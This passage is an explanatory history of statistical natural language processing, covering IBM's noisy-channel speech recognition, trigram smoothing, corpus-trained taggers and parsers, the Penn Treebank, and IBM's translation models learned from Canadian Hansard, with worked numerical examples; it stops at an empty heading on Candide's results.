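# The statistical revolution in natural language processing: from hand-written rules to corpora

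## Hand-written grammars, speech recognition and Jelinek's remark

Natural language processing is the branch of computing that deals with human language, in tasks such as transcribing speech, translating, answering typed questions and extracting facts from reports. Until the late 1980s, most researchers built language programs around a hand-written grammar, a set of expert-written rules specifying which word sequences are sentences and what structure they have. By the late 1990s, most of the field had switched to statistical methods, which choose the most probable analysis or translation using probabilities derived from a corpus, a large machine-readable collection of real text or transcribed speech.

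The change started in speech recognition, in an IBM group that the information theorist Frederick Jelinek (1932–2010) ran from 1972. Many people know him mainly for joking that his system got better whenever he fired a linguist. The joke, and why some people found it offensive, is easier to understand with some knowledge of what linguists were supposed to contribute to such a system.

### Four rules and one sentence

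The central component was usually a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It needed a dictionary listing the parts of speech of each word, and rules like these:

- sentence = noun phrase + verb phrase
- noun phrase = determiner + noun, or noun phrase + prepositional phrase
- verb phrase = verb + noun phrase, or verb phrase + prepositional phrase
- prepositional phrase = preposition + noun phrase

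In "The captain inspected the ship with the camera," the parser can attach "with the camera" to the verb phrase, meaning the captain used a camera, or to "the ship", meaning the ship has a camera on it. Both analyses obey every rule, and the grammar has no information about which is more likely, so the parser returns both trees with no reason to prefer either. Adding "in the harbour" raises the number of analyses under these four rules to five. A third prepositional phrase raises it to fourteen, and a fourth to forty-two.

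A grammar writer could add restrictions, such as a dictionary note that people inspect things with instruments and that a camera is an instrument. This works tolerably when the vocabulary is small and the subject fixed. But somebody has to write such a note for every combination of words that matters, and the resulting reading could still be wrong, because the ship might really have a camera.

Ordinary text also produces the opposite failure, where the parser finds no analysis. Palmer and Finin, in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, a report on a December 1988 meeting, give a line from an equipment-failure log: "Replaced interlock switch with new one." It has no subject and no determiners, so the four rules cannot parse it. Adding rules that allow a missing subject, a missing determiner, and one noun modifying another would fix this, but those rules would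 also apply to other sentences, so each gain in coverage makes the ranking problem worse. With the new rules, "Ship reports list failures" has three analyses: reports about ships list failures; a ship reports failures of a list; or someone is being told to ship failures of a reports list.

The people who built these systems knew all this. Palmer and Finin describe ten steps in the usual development process. A team picks an application, works out which linguistic phenomena it involves, implements what theory it can find, discovers the gaps, and repeats the process. Robustness gets special attention only in the fourth and final pass. Leaving it until last was a disadvantage in a comparative test in June 1989, where a system that handled 60 per cent of the phenomena robustly could outscore one that handled 80 per cent only under ideal conditions.

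### Counting falls out of favour

Ranking word sequences by probability was an old idea by then. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, the mathematics of communication, in 1948, and researchers in the 1950s applied it to language and much else so eagerly that he warned of a "bandwagon" in 1956. Liberman's 2010 obituary, *Fred Jelinek*, describes that bandwagon as "lying forgotten in a ditch" by 1972, at least for speech and language. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that no statistical model could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and a generation of researchers turned to grammars and logic.

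Researchers also lost funding when a 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the committee that wrote it. In 1969 Pierce published a letter attacking speech recognition work as "an experience, not an experiment". He thought people in the field built elaborate systems that failed and taught nobody anything.

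Liberman's story about Kenneth Church, then a doctoral student at MIT, illustrates the mood of the late 1970s. Liberman suggested that Church attach probabilities to the rules of a grammar, using counts from a collection of transcriptions. Church replied with a saying of one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Church later became a leading advocate of counting. His history of the field, *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), describes empiricism as dominant in the 1950s, rationalism in the 1970s and empiricism again in the 1990s.

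### How the IBM recogniser worked

IBM went against the trend for largely commercial reasons that had little to do with theories of language. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the text of a 2009 award lecture on speech recognition and machine translation, Jelinek recalls that people at IBM worried computers would one day be powerful enough for every customer, and that business would then dry up. Speech recognition was attractive because it was expected to use a lot of computing power. Jelinek came for a summer job in 1972 and was running the group within months.

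Most of IBM's competitors were in a six-year project that ARPA, the US defence research agency, had begun in 1971. By Jelinek's account, nearly all the project's participants relied on stored templates and hand-written rules. The exception was the Dragon system of Jim and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon. Their methods resembled IBM's, and IBM hired them.

Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, and they treated recognition as a standard problem from that subject, the noisy channel. The speaker has a string of words W in mind. Speaking turns it into a sound signal A, which is W in garbled form. The recogniser observes A and must find the most probable W. By Bayes' rule,

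$$P(W|A) = \frac{P(A|W)\,P(W)}{P(A)}$$

and since P(A) is the same whichever W one considers, it drops out of the comparison:

$$\hat W = \arg\max_W P(A|W)\,P(W)$$

The first factor, the acoustic model, gives the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound. The second, the language model, gives the probability that someone would say W. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sound fits "inspected the chips" better than "inspected the ships" by 3 to 2, but that "inspected the ships" is ten times as common in this speaker's line of work. The products are then in the ratio 3 to 20, so the recogniser prints "ships".

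The group had to model both factors and then search for the best W. It first converted each hundredth of a second of speech into one of 200 symbols, so that A became a string of symbols. For the acoustic model it used hidden Markov models, in which a word is a chain of states, with a probability for each move from state to state and for each sound symbol produced along the way. Stringing the chains together gives P(A|W) for a whole sentence. The search could not try every string of words, since a 5,000-word vocabulary allows about 10^37 strings of ten words. IBM instead used a version of the Viterbi algorithm, which extends many partial solutions in parallel and keeps only the best route to each point. The group accepted that this would sometimes miss the best string.

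The group at first avoided estimating P(W). Its early test sentences came from an artificial grammar, New Raleigh, which picked words at random from lists and produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Because the grammar had generated the sentences, the group knew their probabilities exactly. The group also invented perplexity, a measure of how hard such a task is, defined as two raised to the power of the entropy. New Raleigh had a perplexity of about 7, so the recogniser faced, on average, as much uncertainty as in a choice among seven equally likely words.

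Around 1978 the group moved to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Speakers had to pause between words, and the group trained the acoustic model separately for each of them. The resulting system, Tangora, took its name from a champion typist and ran at close to the speed of speech by 1984. Now P(W) was a serious problem. Jelinek writes that the group thought the answer ought to have something to do with English grammar. What it adopted, at the suggestion of the computer designer John Cocke, was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it:

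$$P(W) \approx P(w_1,w_2)\,P(w_3|w_1,w_2)\,P(w_4|w_2,w_3)\cdots P(w_k|w_{k-2},w_{k-1})$$

This is plainly wrong as a theory of English, since the next word can depend on a word from much earlier in the sentence. Its advantage is that one can estimate every term by counting. If "inspected the" occurs 40 times in the corpus and "ship" follows it 6 times, the estimated probability of "ship" is 6/40, or 0.15.

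Raw counts fail, however, when a speaker says something new. If "inspected the frigate" never occurs in the corpus, its estimated probability is zero, so the product for the whole sentence is also zero, and the recogniser will get the sentence wrong however clearly the speaker pronounces it. This happens often, because a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, far more than any corpus can contain. Larger corpora don't solve the problem. In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM counted 75,349,888 distinct trigrams in about 366 million words of English, and 53,737,350 of them, or 71 per cent, occurred exactly once. Since most of the trigrams occurred only once, many other valid ones must have been absent by chance.

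The remedy is smoothing, which means adjusting the estimates so that unseen sequences do not get probability zero. IBM's first version was a weighted average of three frequencies, for the trigram, for the bigram (the last two words only) and for the single word:

$$\hat P(w_k|w_{k-2},w_{k-1}) = \lambda_3 f(w_k|w_{k-2},w_{k-1}) + \lambda_2 f(w_k|w_{k-1}) + \lambda_1 f(w_k)$$

The three weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Say they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that "frigate" follows "the" 20 times in 100,000 and makes up 30 of the corpus's 2,000,000 words. The estimate for "frigate" after "inspected the" is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.000015, or about 0.00006. That is small, but a clear enough sound can now outweigh it. The weights have to be fitted on text that was not used for the counts. The trigram frequencies always fit the original text best, so fitting the weights on that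 text would put all the weight on the trigrams and bring the zeros back.

A smoothed trigram model avoids both problems of the four-rule grammar. It assigns some probability to any string of words from its vocabulary, including "Replaced interlock switch with new one", and it can always rank two candidates. But it provides no structure, and it predicts each word from only the two before it. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) opens with a passage generated at random by a trigram model of Jane Austen's novels. The passage includes the words "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed", in which any three neighbouring words look like Austen but the whole is nonsense.

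People from the grammar tradition found it hard to take this approach seriously. Bob Moore, a contributor to Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, first heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure that it "could not possibly be useful". About five years later he began to change his mind.

### "Every time I fire a linguist"

The joke comes in several wordings. hal's blog post *Very sad news* (2010), from the day after Jelinek's death, gives the popular one, "Every time I fire a linguist the performance of the recognizer improves", and the milder one printed in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up." The speech researcher Roger K. Moore, writing in 2005, gives "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist", with much the same ending, and places the remark at a speech recognition workshop in 1985. According to Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek*,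 the textbook relies on Jelinek's own recollection and places it in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988. That was the evaluation workshop that Palmer and Finin wrote up.

The 1988 date has better support. Palmer and Finin confirm that Jelinek opened the second day at Wayne with a talk on how to evaluate parsers. In a 2004 talk, printed the next year as "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", Jelinek quoted the line as "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves". He said he had long hoped the story was apocryphal, but accepted that he had said something like it. Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, noticed that Jelinek's slides apparently cite the Wayne talk as the source. The printed version also lists that talk, though with the year misprinted as 1998. But all of this testimony comes from long afterwards,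 and the published report of the workshop does not contain the remark, so the exact words are lost. Jelinek may also have made the remark more than once, so Moore's 1985 date could be right as well.

Jelinek may not have actually fired anyone. Steve Young, a fellow speech researcher, told a version in which one of the linguists resigned and Jelinek hired an engineer instead. Performance improved, so Jelinek encouraged a second linguist to find other work, and it improved again. Young introduced this with "the story goes", and it is best read as an anecdote. In the 2009 lecture, Jelinek says that IBM's management thought a speech group would need linguists, so it temporarily transferred Fred Damerau, Stan Petrick and Jane Robinson from its linguistics group. All three later "returned to their original group", which suggests that they were not fired.

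Jelinek's account isn't fully reliable either. He dates the linguists' return to about the time of the move to natural speech, around 1978. But Zwicky (2015), in *Jane J. Robinson*, writes that Robinson worked at SRI, a research institute in California, for the 14 years before she retired in 1987, so she must have arrived in about 1973. Either the linguists left the speech group much earlier than Jelinek remembered, or Robinson did not leave with the other two. When Jelinek spoke at Wayne, they had been gone for about ten years by his dating, or about fifteen by the earlier date.

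There is even less evidence for the claimed improvement. No version of the remark gives recognition rates from before and after a linguist left. The closest thing to a real event is Jelinek's memory of the search for a language model, when Petrick told the group, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar." Petrick never did, the phrase became a standing joke in the group, and the trigram model filled the role meant for the grammar. So for natural speech, the recogniser seems to have had no linguist's grammar whose removal could have helped.

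This fits the explanation Jelinek gave in 2004, that the group had nothing against linguistics but had struggled to get linguistic knowledge into a statistical system in a useful form. The 2009 lecture gives an example in which the group hoped to improve its predictions by using the parts of speech of the preceding words, and it didn't work. Jelinek wasn't fond of the models that did work either. Liberman (2010), in *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics*, recalls that Jelinek's favourite adjective for trigram-type models was "moronic", and takes this as a sincere challenge to everyone, including Jelinek himself, to do better.

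The joke reflects a serious opinion about who should supply the grammar. Jelinek and his colleagues remained "sure" that a grammatical approach would beat trigrams if they could extract the grammar statistically from a large number of analysed sentences. In 1987 they commissioned the University of Lancaster to produce such a collection. They were willing to sacrifice some quality for quantity if necessary, and they wanted intelligent native speakers rather than linguists to mark up the sentences, reasoning that the mistakes would cancel out.

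## Tagging and parsing learned from annotated text

IBM wanted the Lancaster sentences for parsing, but annotated text first proved useful for a smaller problem, part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a text as noun, verb, determiner and so on. Parsers depend on these labels, and a speech synthesiser needs them to determine whether "wind" rhymes with "find". DeRose (1988), in *Grammatical Category Disambiguation by Statistical Optimization*, measured how often the label is in doubt in the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English that people had already tagged. Only about 11.5 per cent of the vocabulary can take more than one tag, but many of these words are common, and they make up over 40 per cent of the running text.

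### Choosing between sequences of tags

A statistical tagger can use the noisy-channel idea from speech recognition. The tags are the hidden message and the words are what one observes. The tagger looks for the sequence of tags t that gives the highest value of

$$\prod_i P(t_i|t_{i-1})\,P(w_i|t_i)$$

The first factor is the probability of a tag given the tag before it. The second is the probability that a word with this tag is the word w. Both come from simple counts, if someone has already tagged a large enough corpus.

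Suppose, with invented figures for the word "saw", that half of determiners are followed directly by a noun and one in a thousand by a past-tense verb, and that "saw" accounts for 0.0001 of all nouns and 0.01 of all past-tense verbs. After "the", the noun scores 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 and the verb 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The noun scores five times higher, although "saw" makes up a much larger share of past-tense verbs than of nouns. After "she", the probability of a noun might be 0.002 and that of a past-tense verb 0.2. The noun then scores 0.0000002 and the verb 0.002, so the verb is by far the more likely tag.

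Each choice of tag affects the next, so the tagger has to compare whole sequences, and their number grows exponentially with length. CLAWS, an earlier tagger from Lancaster, scored every sequence. DeRose calculated that the longest ambiguous stretch in the Brown Corpus, at 18 words, would have 1,492,992 possible sequences. The solution was to keep only the best sequence leading to each possible tag at each word, as IBM's recogniser did, so that the time needed grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

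### The taggers of 1988

Kenneth Church, by then at Bell Laboratories, used a slightly different formula. In *A Stochastic Parts Program and Noun Phrase Parser for Unrestricted Text* (Church 1988), he multiplied the probability of the tag given the word by the probability of the tag given the two tags that follow it. This context is longer than in the "saw" example and comes after the word instead of before it, so the program works backwards from the end of the sentence.

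Church's formula also reverses the word factor, using P(t|w) instead of P(w|t). By Bayes' rule, P(w|t) is P(t|w)P(w)/P(t). P(w) is the same for every candidate tag and can be ignored, but P(t) varies, and leaving out the division by P(t) favors common tags. If nouns were five times as common as past-tense verbs, this change alone would raise the odds in favor of the noun in "the saw" from five to one to twenty-five to one.

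Church's best argument for counting uses the sentence "I see a bird". Webster's dictionary lists "I", "see" and "a" as possible nouns and "bird" as a possible verb. A grammar can't simply rule out the silly readings, because if it accepts "city school committee meeting" as a noun phrase, it must also accept "I see a bird" as one. In the Brown Corpus, however, "see" is a verb 771 times out of 772. Counts could also replace many hand-written rules. Fidditch, a rule-based parser by Donald Hindle, had a rule preferring a preposition to a noun before the start of a noun phrase. In the corpus, a preposition precedes a determiner 43,924 times and a noun precedes one 1,135 times. These counts capture much the same preference, and nobody has to write and debug a rule.

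Church reported 95 to 99 per cent of tags correct, "depending on the definition of 'correct'", and two errors in a 400-word news story. These figures are encouraging but loose, since the paper describes no systematic test. DeRose, using pairs of tags and the frequency of each tag for each word, got 96 per cent on the whole Brown Corpus. TAGGIT, a 1971 program with 3,300 hand-written context rules, had tagged about 77 per cent of the same corpus correctly. But DeRose's counts came from the text used for the test, so the test contained no unknown words. DeRose thought that accuracy would differ little on other text.

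Church accepted Chomsky's point that a model with a short window cannot decide what is grammatical, but he found that such crude models still worked for tagging because tags rarely depend on distant words. Most of the information about a word's tag also comes from the word itself. Church estimated that someone who knows only the next two tags is left with about 2 bits of uncertainty about a word's tag, as much as in a choice among four equally likely options, while someone who knows only the word is left with about 0.25 bits.

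### A hand-written tagger wins

The best evidence against the statistical taggers came nine years later, when Samuelsson and Voutilainen tested a trigram tagger against EngCG-2 in *Comparing a Linguistic and a Stochastic Tagger* (1997). EngCG-2 has a large dictionary and 3,600 hand-written constraints. It starts with every possible analysis of each word and uses the constraints to discard those that do not fit the context. Where no constraint applies, it leaves the word ambiguous.

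They trained the statistical tagger on 357,000 words of the Brown Corpus, re-annotated with EngCG's tags, and tested both programs on 55,000 words of new journalistic, scientific and technical text. Two experts had tagged the test text independently, without seeing either program's output. To make the comparison fair, they also let the statistical tagger keep more than one tag for a word when the choice was uncertain. When an average of 1.026 tags per word remained, the statistical tagger had discarded the correct tag for 3.72 per cent of words, against 0.43 per cent for EngCG-2. At 1.070 tags per word, the figures were 2.80 and 0.10 per cent. The statistical tagger therefore made between 8.6 and 28 times as many errors.

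This large gap is hard to explain away. The statistical tagger was respectable, with an error rate of 3.51 per cent on unseen parts of the Brown Corpus, and its learning curve had flattened, so more training text of the same sort would not have helped much. Its error rate rose to about 4.7 per cent when it had to choose one tag for every word of the new text, almost entirely because of gaps in its dictionary. That counts against DeRose's optimism about other text. Words it had never seen accounted for 2.0 of those 4.7 points, so EngCG-2's bigger dictionary must explain part of its lead, but probably not most of it.

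Voutilainen was the main author of EngCG-2, which calls for some caution, though the experts' independent tagging protects against the most obvious bias. A bigger qualification is the labour of writing the rules, which Samuelsson and Voutilainen did not measure. They say the rules "certainly took a considerable effort to write" and concede that a tagger with 95 to 97 per cent accuracy may well take less work with statistical methods. The rules also drew on annotated text as well as introspection. Whenever a new constraint threw out an analysis marked as correct in the 357,000-word corpus, someone fixed either the constraint or the corpus. EngCG-2's developers had therefore fitted it by hand to the same text that was used to train its statistical rival.

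The two approaches also worked well together. In *Tagging accurately*, Tapanainen and Voutilainen (1994) ran hand-written rules first and left the remaining ambiguities to a statistical tagger. The combined system tagged 98.5 per cent of words correctly in 27,000 words of unseen text, making at most half as many errors as the statistical tagger alone.

### Paying people to annotate

Church and DeRose both depended on the Brown Corpus, which had taken many years to tag. A parser needs a treebank, a corpus in which people have marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. Treebanks are even slower to make. Jelinek recalls that "Lancaster housewives led by a high school drop-out" annotated the treebank IBM commissioned.

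In 1987, Jelinek went to the US defence research agency to argue that America needed a large shared corpus like the one Britain was about to have. IBM could not host it, because owners of useful texts would charge a rich company too much for the rights. Jelinek and the agency's Charles Wayne chose the University of Pennsylvania, which led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes corpora to its members.

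One of the first things it distributed was the Penn Treebank. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the treebank's first phase, from 1989 to 1992. By November 1992 the treebank held 4.9 million words with part-of-speech tags, and 2.9 million of these also had tree structures. Most of the text was Dow Jones newswire, and the Brown Corpus supplied another 1.2 million words. The rest included computer manuals and government advice on canning vegetables.

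The team used 36 tags plus 12 for punctuation and symbols, compared with 87 in the Brown Corpus. The team dropped distinctions that a user could recover from the word itself, such as separate tags for the forms of "be" and "have", so that there would be more examples of each tag to count.

A program annotated the text first, and people corrected its output. The team initially used Church's tagger for the tags. They tested this method on eight 2,000-word samples. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four samples from scratch and corrected machine output for the other four.

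| | Tagging by hand | Correcting the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Errors against a checked version | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Correcting the machine's tags was faster than tagging by hand and left fewer errors, although people might be expected to accept the machine's mistakes. The result probably overstates the benefit a little, because the samples came from the Brown Corpus, which Church had used to train the tagger. Even so, at 20 minutes per 1,000 words, one person would need only about 120 hours to correct as much text as Samuelsson and Voutilainen used for training. That helps explain why most researchers preferred statistical taggers even though a hand-written one could beat them.

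The trees were harder to annotate. The Fidditch parser produced a first version, leaving prepositional phrases and other uncertain pieces unattached, and annotators attached them with a mouse. After three or four months' practice, they could annotate 750 to over 1,000 words an hour. The team estimated that five people working three hours a day could annotate 2.5 million words a year. To keep up the pace, the team stopped requiring some distinctions that annotators could not make consistently, such as always separating what a verb requires from what is optional.

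Annotators corrected most of the corpus only once, and Marcus and colleagues put the error rate of its tags at about 3 per cent. This limits what can be learned from testing on such text. *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Taggers* (1998) cites two taggers that scored 96.86 and 97.39 per cent on Wall Street Journal text with this error rate. The half-point difference between them is much smaller than the error rate of the tags they were scored against. Agreement between annotators also depends on the tags. Church argued in 1992 that experts disagree about at least 3 per cent of words even after discussion. The two experts in the 1997 test, using tags that avoid vague distinctions of meaning, agreed on 99.3 per cent before discussion and on all but 21 words after it.

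Other researchers began using the treebank at once. Marcus told the project's funders in September 1993 that about half the papers at that summer's workshop on large corpora had relied on it.

### Counting rules is not enough

With a treebank, one can assign probabilities to the rules of a grammar, as Liberman had suggested to Church. The probability of a rule is the number of times annotators used it divided by the number of phrases of that type. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules.

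In the earlier example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 verb phrases in a treebank consist of a verb phrase and a prepositional phrase, and that 400 of 2,000 noun phrases consist of a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase. These invented counts give the two rules probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The two trees for "The captain inspected the ship with the camera" are the same except that one uses the first rule and the other uses the second. The tree that attaches "with the camera" to the verb is therefore 1.5 times as probable as the tree that attaches it to the noun.

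The parser can now choose between trees, but it makes the same choice whatever the words are, so it also parses "the ship with the funnel" as though the captain used a funnel to inspect the ship. Magerman (1994), in *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, gives two examples from computer manuals, "Print the file in the buffer" and "Print the file on the printer". "In the buffer" describes the file, while "on the printer" describes where the printing happens. No set of rule probabilities can get both right, because the competing trees use the same rules in both sentences.

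### An agreed score

Researchers needed a way to compare a parser's tree with a human's to tell whether a new model improved parsing. A committee organised by Ezra Black, a linguist at IBM, produced the PARSEVAL measures. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that also appear in the human's tree, and recall is the share of the human's phrases that also appear in the parser's. In the labelled versions, a phrase counts as a match only if it covers the same words and has the same type in both trees. A third measure counts crossing brackets, where a phrase in one tree overlaps a phrase in the other but neither contains the other.

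These scores can overstate how well a parser works. Under the four rules, each tree for the captain sentence has seven phrases, counting the whole sentence. If the captain used the camera but the parser attaches "with the camera" to "the ship", six of the seven phrases still match. Precision and recall are both 86 per cent, although the parser got the only difficult decision wrong. The mistake does show up in the crossing-brackets measure, because "inspected the ship" overlaps "the ship with the camera".

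Magerman built a parser called SPATTER with the IBM group and trained it on Lancaster's treebank of computer manuals. SPATTER used decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the nearby words, tags and structure and then assign each option a probability. It was compared with Black's hand-written grammar, which Black had spent most of a decade improving to raise its crossing-brackets score. On 1,473 test sentences, the grammar scored 69 per cent and SPATTER 78 per cent.

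SPATTER clearly beat the grammar on the kind of text the grammar was written for, in about as direct a comparison as the period offers. Magerman had also hoped to show that a parser could learn everything from annotated sentences with no linguist involved, but the result did not show this. Only about 35 per cent of SPATTER's trees matched the human ones exactly. Magerman suspected that the main problem was a lack of linguistic sophistication. The parser had no component for word forms, for instance, so what it learned about a singular noun often failed to carry over to the plural. He concluded that linguists should identify which facts matter for a decision and use statistics to weigh them. In a footnote, he added that the simple approach would probably have worked with 10,000 times more data, but that anyone able to collect half a billion annotated sentences could just use the annotators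 instead of a parser.

### Parsing the Wall Street Journal

The next gains came on newspaper text, where SPATTER scored a little over 84 per cent. *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies* (Collins, 1996) described a much simpler model of which pairs of words depend on each other, and it did at least as well. *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing* (Collins, 1997) reported 88.1 per cent precision and 87.5 per cent recall.

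The 1997 parser returns to rule probabilities but labels every phrase with its head word, the word that the rest of the phrase depends on. The rule for "Last week Marks bought Brooks" forms a sentence headed by "bought" from a noun phrase headed by "week", another headed by "Marks", and a verb phrase headed by "bought". Almost no rule this specific occurs often enough to estimate its probability from counts, so Collins breaks it into steps. The model picks the central phrase, then adds the phrases on each side one at a time until it picks a stop symbol. Each step has its own probability given the head word, which Collins smooths by blending it with less specific estimates that ignore the word.

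In a further refinement, the model first chooses what the head word requires, such as one subject for "bought". Without this step, the model treats each phrase as independent of the others and can give a fairly high probability to a verb with two subjects.

This handles Magerman's pair, as long as the training text shows that printing tends to happen "on" things and that files tend to be "in" things. It doesn't handle the example of the captain's camera, because the head word of a prepositional phrase is the preposition. The attachment depends on how strongly "with" is associated with "inspected" and with "ship", regardless of whether the phrase contains "camera" or "funnel".

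Collins trained on sections 2 to 21 of the treebank's Wall Street Journal text, about 40,000 sentences, and tested on the 2,416 sentences of section 23. He kept the test text out of training, which avoided the flaw in DeRose's experiment. The same split was standard in parsing research by the time of *Measuring efficiency in high-accuracy, broad-coverage statistical parsing* (2000), so researchers could compare results without rebuilding each other's programs. However, the headline scores all measured performance on text from one newspaper. Because the 1997 tagger did much worse on unfamiliar text, one should expect these parsers to do worse on text from other sources too.

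### How much linguistics was in the data

These programs learned grammar from annotated text, for which linguists had chosen the tags and phrase types and written the guidelines. Hand-written rules also helped produce the annotations. TAGGIT's 3,300 rules gave the Brown Corpus its first tags, Church trained his tagger on the corrected result, and that tagger and Hindle's rule-based parser then produced the first drafts of the Penn Treebank. Collins added rules for finding head words and a treatment of relative clauses borrowed from an existing grammatical theory.

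Linguists no longer had to rank competing parses or write rules for when a prepositional phrase belongs with the verb. Annotators decided this one sentence at a time, which people find easy, and the program learned the general tendencies from thousands of their decisions. Most of the gain over hand-written grammars seems to have come from this change.

Today's large language models learn mostly by predicting words in unannotated text, and they can answer a question or translate a document without a separate tagger or parser. Researchers now use treebanks mainly to study languages and to test what these models have learned about grammar. The largest shared collection of treebanks, Universal Dependencies, covers well over a hundred languages.

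## Translation learned from parallel text

Training a parser on a treebank required paying annotators, but the Canadian government had already paid for text that could be used to train a translation program. Canadian law requires the proceedings of parliament, known as Hansard, to appear in both English and French, so translators put every speech into the other language. Matching each sentence with its translation turns this record into a parallel corpus. From 1987, IBM's speech group used it to build a program that translated French into English, at first with almost no rules about either language.

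The project grew out of after-lunch walks on which Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer discussed where else their methods might work. Jelinek recalls two candidates, translation and the stock market. The group wanted English output because its members could judge it, and chose French as the source language because it is fairly close to English and Hansard was available. None of them spoke French, so four took a two-week course.

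Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) report in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* that they obtained about 100 million words of English with the corresponding French. A program extracted about three million sentence pairs by comparing sentence lengths, and in about 99 per cent of the pairs the two sentences were translations of each other.

### The speech formula with French in it

To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E with the highest value of P(F|E)P(E). This is the noisy-channel formula from speech recognition, with the French treated as a garbled version of an English original. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues conceded that this is "fanciful at best" as an account of how people translate. They were concerned with whether they could estimate the two probabilities well enough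 to get acceptable translations.

The language model P(E), usually a trigram model, assigns higher probability to good English. To test it alone, the group scrambled 38 sentences of fewer than 11 words and had a trigram model find the most probable order for each. It restored 24 sentences exactly and reordered another 8 without changing their meaning. The other 6 came out garbled, such as "In our missions research organization has two."

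The translation model, P(F|E), favours English sentences with the right words to account for the French. It can be very bad at French word order, because the program never has to write French. The group could have estimated P(E|F) directly, but then a single crude model would have had to produce well-formed English on its own.

Dividing the work between a translation model and a language model leaves some errors undetected. Given "Jean aime Marie", a translation model that ignores word order scores "John loves Mary", "loves John Mary" and "Mary loves John" equally. The language model will give "loves John Mary" a low score, but its scores are no good basis for choosing "John loves Mary" over "Mary loves John".

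### Learning a dictionary from two sentences

The translation model needs t(f|e), the probability that the English word e produces the French word f. These probabilities could be estimated by counting if each sentence pair came with an alignment, a record of which words correspond to which. Hansard has no alignments, so IBM guessed the probabilities, used them to estimate the alignments, counted words in the estimated alignments to get better probabilities, and repeated the process.

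In Model 1, the simplest of IBM's five models, every French word comes from one word of the English sentence or from an invisible "empty word", which the following example ignores. Suppose the whole corpus is "the house / la maison" and "the flower / la fleur". It contains three distinct French words, so every translation probability starts at 1/3.

In each sentence pair, a French word has one unit of credit, which it divides among the English words in proportion to the current probabilities:

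$$\text{credit from } f \text{ to } e = \frac{t(f|e)}{\sum_i t(f|e_i)}$$

In the first round all the probabilities are equal, so the model splits each French word's count evenly between the two English words in its pair. "The" receives 0.5 from "la" in each pair, which makes 1, and 0.5 each from "maison" and "fleur". Dividing by its total of 2 gives 0.5 for t(la|the) and 0.25 each for t(maison|the) and t(fleur|the). "House" receives 0.5 each from "la" and "maison", so both of its probabilities are 0.5.

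In the second round the model still splits the credit for "la" evenly, but not the credit for "maison". The probability of "maison" is 0.25 given "the" and 0.5 given "house", so "the" gets 1/3 of the credit and "house" gets 2/3. "The" now has 1 from "la", 1/3 from "maison" and 1/3 from "fleur", so t(la|the) rises to 1 ÷ (5/3), or 0.6. "House" has 1/2 from "la" and 2/3 from "maison", so t(maison|house) rises to (2/3) ÷ (7/6), or about 0.57.

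| English → French | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the → la | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| the → maison | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| house → maison | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| house → la | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

With more rounds, the probabilities of the two correct translations approach 1. The only evidence is that "la" and "the" both occur in both pairs, but each round raises the probability that one translates the other. As "the" accounts for more of "la", "house" accounts for more of "maison". Brown and colleagues also proved that Model 1 reaches the same answer from any set of nonzero starting values.

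"The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation" (1993) describes models trained on 1,778,620 pairs of English and French sentences. Training began with more than 2.4 billion word-translation probabilities, all equal. After twelve rounds, an English word had about 39 possible French translations left on average. For "the", the most probable were "le", "la" and "les".

The program learned translations specific to parliament along with general French. In the group's 1990 experiment, the most probable translation of "hear" was "bravo", at 0.992, which is correct for Hansard but wrong almost everywhere else. The pairing arose because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

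### Four more models

The later models add what Model 1 leaves out:

- Model 2 adds position. French words near the start of a sentence usually come from English words near the start, so the model learns a probability for each pairing of positions.
- Model 3 adds the number of French words that each English word produces. "Not" most often produces two, "ne" and "pas".
- Model 4 adds word classes. A program sorts each vocabulary into about 50 classes, and the placement of a French word depends on its class and on where the French for the preceding English word went. The model can therefore learn that French adjectives tend to follow their nouns, and a phrase can move as a unit.
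- Model 5 excludes impossible alignments. Models 3 and 4 waste probability on arrangements that are not sentences at all, for example with two words in the same position.

Training the richer models from arbitrary values can end in a poor solution, so each model starts from the final values of the one before.

In all five models, several English words cannot jointly produce one French word. "To go" is "aller" in French, but the models have to treat "go" as producing "aller" and "to" as producing nothing.

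### Candide's results

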